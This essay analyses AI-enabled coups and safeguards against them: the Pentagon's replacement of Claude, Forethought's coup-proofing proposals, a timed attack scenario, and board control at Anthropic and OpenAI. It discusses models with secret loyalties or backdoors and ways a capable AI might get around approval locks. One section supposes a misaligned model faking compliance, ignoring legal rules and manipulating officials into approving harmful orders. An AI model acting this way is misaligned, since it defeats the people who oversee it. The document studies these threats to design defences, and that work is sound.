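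### The Pentagon's suppliers

The U.S. Defense Department came to depend on one AI model despite having chosen four suppliers. In July 2025 it picked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI to supply advanced AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. Anthropic's models had become deeply embedded in the systems of the military and its major vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

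One of those systems was Maven, which the software company Palantir runs for the department and which used Anthropic's Claude to sort and analyze intelligence. Michael's complaint fits such classified work better than it fits the whole department. For unclassified work, staff had a shared portal called GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini and had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). So the department used two developers' models, but many of its people relied mainly on one or the other.

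The department's relationship with Anthropic broke down early in 2026 over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. In February it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Because the department had relied on two different laws, two courts heard the case. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the department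 had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national security risk. The ruling left in place restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Replacing Claude took more than seven months. The department had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of so many systems that the work ran into the autumn, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article that draws on the BBC. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

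Most accounts of whether the change did harm come from people with a stake in the answer. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or read an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

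Seven months is far too slow for stopping a coup, even though it is quick for replacing military technology. If officers learned one night that plotters controlled their AI adviser, they would need another system already running, with its own data and people who knew how to use it. The department moved closer to this on August 31, when it added ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It is offering them to 3 million military and civilian workers, but people with access to three models may not use all three. Forethought's scenario also begins with several suppliers, and the danger comes from most officers choosing the best one.

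The dispute also tests Forethought's hope that an AI company's contract terms could restrain a government because the government cannot change them alone. The department could not make Anthropic change its terms, but it could find suppliers with terms it accepted. If the military had been unable to replace Claude, Anthropic's terms would have constrained it more, but it would also have had no fallback if the model failed or someone corrupted it.

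## Proposals for dividing control over advanced AI

In 2025, Forethought proposed several remedies for AI-enabled coups, including buying military AI from more than one developer, as the Pentagon now does. The others concern who may give orders to AI systems, who inspects them, and who else can use equally capable ones. Forethought wanted developers and governments to adopt these remedies before AI could help much with a coup. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, roughly the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself, though he called the number "very made up".

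### AI workforces loyal to one leader

If AI systems that obey only one leader replace soldiers and officials, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Forethought therefore proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that governments require this in contracts and laws. It also proposed that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Different officials would command different systems, and several would have to approve the most dangerous orders.

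For example, a defense minister might be free to send armed drones along the border but need two of three other officials to agree before sending them into the capital. The choice of officials matters as much as their number. Three deputies whom the minister can dismiss would add little protection, but if the three include a senior judge and someone chosen by the legislature, the minister has to win over at least one person who does not depend on him.

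Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that AI systems could follow the law too closely. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain. The law is also often unclear, and Filan said he was only 90 percent sure that the Constitution, which mentions an army and a navy, allows an air force. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. A country that automates its army decides in advance, perhaps unintentionally, which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis.

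Davidson suggested that AI systems could follow the ruling they predict the Supreme Court would make if its judges were acting in good faith. He added the good-faith condition because the judges might join a coup. But then the AI system has to decide when judges have stopped acting in good faith, and a misaligned or secretly loyal system could abuse that discretion.

Governments may also object to restrictions that a private company has built into its AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human control over weapons is fragile if a supplier decides which options, refusals and defaults an officer sees. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this. A legislature could settle it by writing the refusals into law, so that neither the company nor the defense ministry could change them alone.

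### Exclusive access to the best AI

If a few officials have much better AI for hacking and strategy than everyone else, others may be unable to foresee or stop their plans. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share powerful AI with several independent bodies, including the legislature and official watchdogs. A parliamentary committee could use it to search a military system's code for backdoors, or to work out how a president might abuse a proposed emergency power. Forethought also recommends that developers disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, so that outsiders can notice large unexplained projects.

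*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which applies ideas about constitutional checks to AI, recommends oversight bodies with the power to subpoena evidence. Without that power, even a committee with good AI cannot examine records that a ministry refuses to hand over. The paper also recommends public AI infrastructure, so that the state and its citizens do not depend entirely on companies. However, if the committee and the ministry use the same model, the committee matches the ministry's ability but is not independent of it.

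### Developers that inspect one another

Davidson thinks two AI companies would provide much of the protection that a larger number could. Each would train its models in its own way and inspect the other's for secret loyalties. The military would use both companies' models. For instance, one company's AI might control a robot while the other's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both systems. A company planning a coup would also be less likely to succeed if a competitor's AI ran half of the military.

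There are few developers to choose from. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If the army, the police and the courts each chose a different one of these three, the legislature would have to share a supplier with a body it is supposed to check, or use a smaller developer's model, which would probably be weaker.

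Some of the separation can happen inside a company. One team shapes a model's goals in the last stages of training, and another tests whether the model has dangerous goals. If the first team can read the testers' code, it can train the model to pass the tests. Davidson wants companies to keep the two teams apart, much as the clerics in Iran's army did not need the officers' approval to advance. He also points out that security at AI companies focuses on stopping people from copying the weights, whereas installing a secret loyalty requires changing them. A two-person rule would need to cover changes to the weights as well as access to them.

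He also suggested that companies could deposit copies of their weights in a secure facility. Inspectors with better methods could then test a model years after its release, and the company could not destroy the evidence. To check that a deposited copy is the model in use, inspectors could compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from each set of weights that almost certainly differ if the weights do. This check would work only if the company computed its hash from the weights it actually runs. Later tests would come too late to stop a coup that had already happened, but an executive might hesitate to leave evidence he could not delete.

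### A single national project

Some people want the U.S. government to develop the most advanced AI in one central project. Forethought advised against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wanted any such project to have safeguards against a coup from the start. The project would need rules on what its AI may do, outside inspectors, congressional oversight, and access to its models for several bodies, so that neither its director nor the president had sole control.

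Davidson told AXRP that a well-designed project could still be safer than the present arrangement. Little now restrains the heads of AI companies, and no explicit rule stops a president from demanding AI without guardrails. He thought several regulated projects would be safer than one, because a single project has no competitor with a comparable model that could inspect its work. Its managers could fund two teams to train models separately, but both would have the same employer.

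### Counterparts in coup-proofing

Most of these proposals resemble older safeguards:

| Older safeguard | Counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counterweights | Military AI from several developers, under different officials | The models may share a flaw or a loyalty |
| Competing security agencies | Independent audits, including by another developer's AI | Auditors may see only what the developer shows them |
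| Political officers | Monitors that report to several bodies outside the chain of command | They can raise the alarm but not resist |
| Two-person rules and permissive action links | Several approvals for dangerous orders | They cover only actions that need approval |
| Rotation | None in Forethought's report | |

The table leaves out one common method of coup-proofing, giving the most important posts to relatives and other people close to the ruler, because its AI equivalent is dangerous. Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Assad both used this method to protect themselves, and an AI workforce that obeys one leader would protect that leader more effectively. Forethought instead wants to protect institutions from anyone who might seize control of them, including the ruler.

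Rotating officers has no obvious counterpart for AI because it works by breaking personal ties, and an AI model's dispositions do not depend on such ties. A new copy of the same model has the same dispositions, including any secret loyalty. Replacing a copy can still remove notes and instructions it has accumulated, or an intruder who has broken into one machine, but it does not fix a problem that began in training.

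Switching to another developer's model might help. Suppose each model has an independent 5 percent chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. If a ministry uses one model all year, the chance that a disloyal model serves the whole year is 5 percent, however often the ministry changes copies. If it switches to a different developer's model every three months, the chance that all four are disloyal is about one in 160,000 (0.05⁴), but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴). Switching therefore helps against a plot that needs a year of bad advice, but it can make things worse if the plotter needs only one night and can tell when a model loyal to him is in use. A newer version from the same developer is a poorer replacement because it may inherit the earlier version's loyalty.

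Filan pointed out on AXRP that employees often switch between AI companies, which makes secrets harder to keep and may stop one company from getting far ahead. Davidson replied that a company could hardly tell its staff about a coup without word getting out, whether or not they changed jobs. Governments could rotate the officials who approve dangerous orders, so that none gets used to approving everything the same commander asks for. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority to make decisions expires unless someone renews it. That would force a regular review, though officials might renew the same model's authority every time.

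### An attack that takes twenty minutes

A counterweight has to notice an attack, decide what to do and act before the attackers finish. In Kenya in 1982, loyal forces had the hours they needed to recapture the radio station, but an attack by AI systems might leave a counterweight only minutes to respond.

Suppose that at 2:00 a.m. an official with stolen credentials orders AI-controlled drones and communications systems to isolate the capital and occupy the parliament. The attack takes 20 minutes. A guard force with another developer's AI is stationed outside the city. The times are invented:

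| Time | Guard force | With a lock on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Nobody has noticed yet | The drones wait for a second official's approval |
| 2:02 | A monitoring system raises the alarm | The monitoring system reports the unapproved order |
| 2:07 | The duty officer understands the alarm | The drones are still on the ground |
| 2:20 | The attackers hold the parliament | The drones are still on the ground |
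| 2:22 | Two officials authorize the guard to move | Two officials send police to arrest the plotter |
| 2:52 | The guard arrives, 32 minutes too late | The police arrive |

The guard needs 52 minutes to respond: 2 to notice, 5 to understand, 15 to get authorization and 30 to arrive. Stationing it at the door of the parliament would save the 30 minutes of travel, but it would still start to resist two minutes too late. Better detection can save at most two minutes more, because people spend most of the remaining 22 minutes deciding. In the second case, the lock works even before anyone understands what is happening, because it blocks the order unless a second official approves it. The defenders' delay therefore no longer helps the attacker.

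A government could speed up the guard by letting its AI fight without waiting for people. In this example, the guard would then respond at 2:02. But an error or a hacker could start the guard's own attack just as quickly, and the government would have created a second force that could carry out a coup in minutes. It would be less dangerous to give the guard's AI only the power to stop things, as in Davidson's example of the robot. The AI could not use that power to occupy a parliament, though a wrongful stop could still be disastrous during a foreign attack.

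A lock on the drones would not stop plotters who trick officers into believing that a coup has succeeded, because they do not need to give the drones any orders. A capable attacker might also find a way around the lock. At the higher of Forethought's two rates, an AI system could do about 13 days' thinking during the guard's 52 minutes. Even an imperfect lock may give other defenders time, though. If getting around it takes an hour, the guard reaches the parliament before the drones do. The palace guard in Saigon gained time in the same way in 1960 by holding out until two divisions came to rescue Diem.

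Only the last stage of a takeover has to be fast. Installing a loyalty in a model, getting the model into the army and winning control of the necessary posts could take months, which gives auditors and monitors time to detect the attempt. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson proposed putting AI guards in place early, so that they would already be maintaining a balance of power when events begin to move very fast. The guards would follow the law and their organization's rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. They could work at an attacker's speed, provided that they did not share its loyalties. They would also need some authority to stop an action themselves, because waiting for sleeping people to respond to a report would bring back most of the delay in the example.

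### Delay and additional misusers

Requiring a second person's approval takes time. Suppose a ministry's staff give its AI systems 10,000 instructions a day and each approval takes five minutes. Approving all of them would take more than 800 hours of work a day. If only 20 could do serious harm, approving those would take less than two hours. The time needed depends mainly on whether the ministry can identify the dangerous instructions in advance. A clever plotter would try to make this harder by dividing a dangerous task into harmless-looking ones.

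In war, even a five-minute wait for approval may be too long. Red Army commanders complained about waiting for commissars, and a country that requires approvals may lose to an enemy that acts without them. A government could approve some actions in advance, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and still require a second approval for using force inside the country. American presidents similarly authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. In both cases, someone might invoke the exception wrongly or fake the emergency. Using several developers also puts some units at a military disadvantage, since their model will not be the best available.

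Sharing powerful AI with more people creates more opportunities for misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions. The outcome also depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose each holder of a powerful AI has a 2 percent chance a year of trying to seize power. If there is only one holder, and an attempt would succeed half the time, the yearly risk of a takeover is 1 percent. With ten holders, the chance that at least one tries rises to about 18 percent, but each would face nine equally powerful opponents. If an attempt then succeeds only 2 percent of the time, the yearly risk of a takeover falls to about 0.4 percent.

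If the danger is instead that someone releases an engineered virus, the other nine holders may not be able to stop it. Ten holders would then raise the yearly risk from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent if half of all attempts still succeed. Access for legislatures and watchdogs should therefore depend on the skill involved. They might use a model to look for backdoors or plan defenses while the developer keeps the weights, blocks dangerous biology and records how they use the model. Someone independent of the developer would also have to check those records, since the developer could otherwise use them to watch its own inspectors.

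### When nobody gives the order

A misaligned model may act without orders. It could ignore a rule requiring it to obey the law, or pretend to comply until it no longer had to. It might also persuade two officials separately that a harmful order was necessary, so that both genuinely approved it.

Other remedies, such as audits, help against both misaligned models and human plotters. Monitoring computing power can reveal a model running without permission or an executive using an authorized model for a secret project. A lock that requires approvals also works against an AI system if the system cannot obtain the approvals or change the program that checks them. On AXRP, Davidson saw the choice between one AI project and several as the main conflict between guarding against misaligned models and guarding against human plotters. Having several projects makes a coup by one developer harder, but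 they may compete so hard that each spends too little time checking whether its models are safe.

### Safeguards that a leader can remove

A president or chief executive may be able to cancel an audit, dismiss the second approver or change the supplier. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk because their leaders already have so much power, and said that preventing a takeover there sometimes feels "a bit hopeless". Western companies could refuse to sell them AI, or sell it only with guardrails, but he expects this to delay the danger only until China supplies other autocracies.

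In a democracy, a rule protects better if removing it takes time and other people's consent. A president who can abolish a two-person rule by signing an order can then immediately use the AI alone, whereas requiring a vote of the legislature and three months' notice would warn others of the attempt. Davidson hopes that broad agreement among courts, legislators and officials that AI should not serve one leader would make such a rule harder to remove. He also wants employees of AI companies to decide in advance what would make them report wrongdoing. But he would not want an employee to secretly sabotage a training run, even to prevent a coup, because that is so similar to installing a secret loyalty.

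OpenAI's experience shows that the legal authority to dismiss a leader may not be enough if the people who run the company don't accept the decision. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

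### Divided control at Anthropic

Anthropic divides the power to choose its directors between its founders and an independent trust. The company set out the arrangement on October 26, 2026, in its filing to sell shares to the public, and its shares began trading on November 19. The main groups have different powers:

| Group | Power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
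| Seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9 percent |
| Employees | Vote on certain protections and on some disputes over one of the trust's directors |

The founders hold their votes through a single share in a company they own together. If most of them cannot agree, that share follows the public shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in that company. Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups with three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. If one group faces election each year, an outsider would need to win two annual elections to control a majority.

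The trust works somewhat like a counterweight. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the founders, with 50.1 percent, cannot outvote them on their four directors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can only advise and choose directors, who supervise the executives. Because the trust acts through board appointments, it might take weeks to respond.

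The trust's majority also depends on a single seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that, for one designated seat of the trust's four, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate or its decision to remove the director without cause. The employees then decide by vote. Without that seat, the trust would have chosen only three of the seven directors. The committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The final decision belongs to the employees rather than the founders, though at OpenAI the employees sided with the chief executive.

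A vacancy can have a similar effect. One of the trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026, so its directors held three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties on the board under the company's rules before the share sale. As long as those rules applied and the seat stayed empty, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have decided any question on which the trust's directors and the others disagreed. The trust could end his deciding vote by filling the seat.

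Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. The agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how someone might dissolve it. Frazier also found no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

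OpenAI has a clearer rule about releases. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Many of the other directors serve on both boards, which makes it harder for them to oppose the company.

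OpenAI's chief executive, or his designee, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. The committee is therefore a counterweight, because it has to notice the danger and act in time. If it were a lock, the model would stay unreleased until the committee approved it. Neither arrangement would do much about a model that executives use only inside the company, and a plotter at an AI developer would probably start with such a model.
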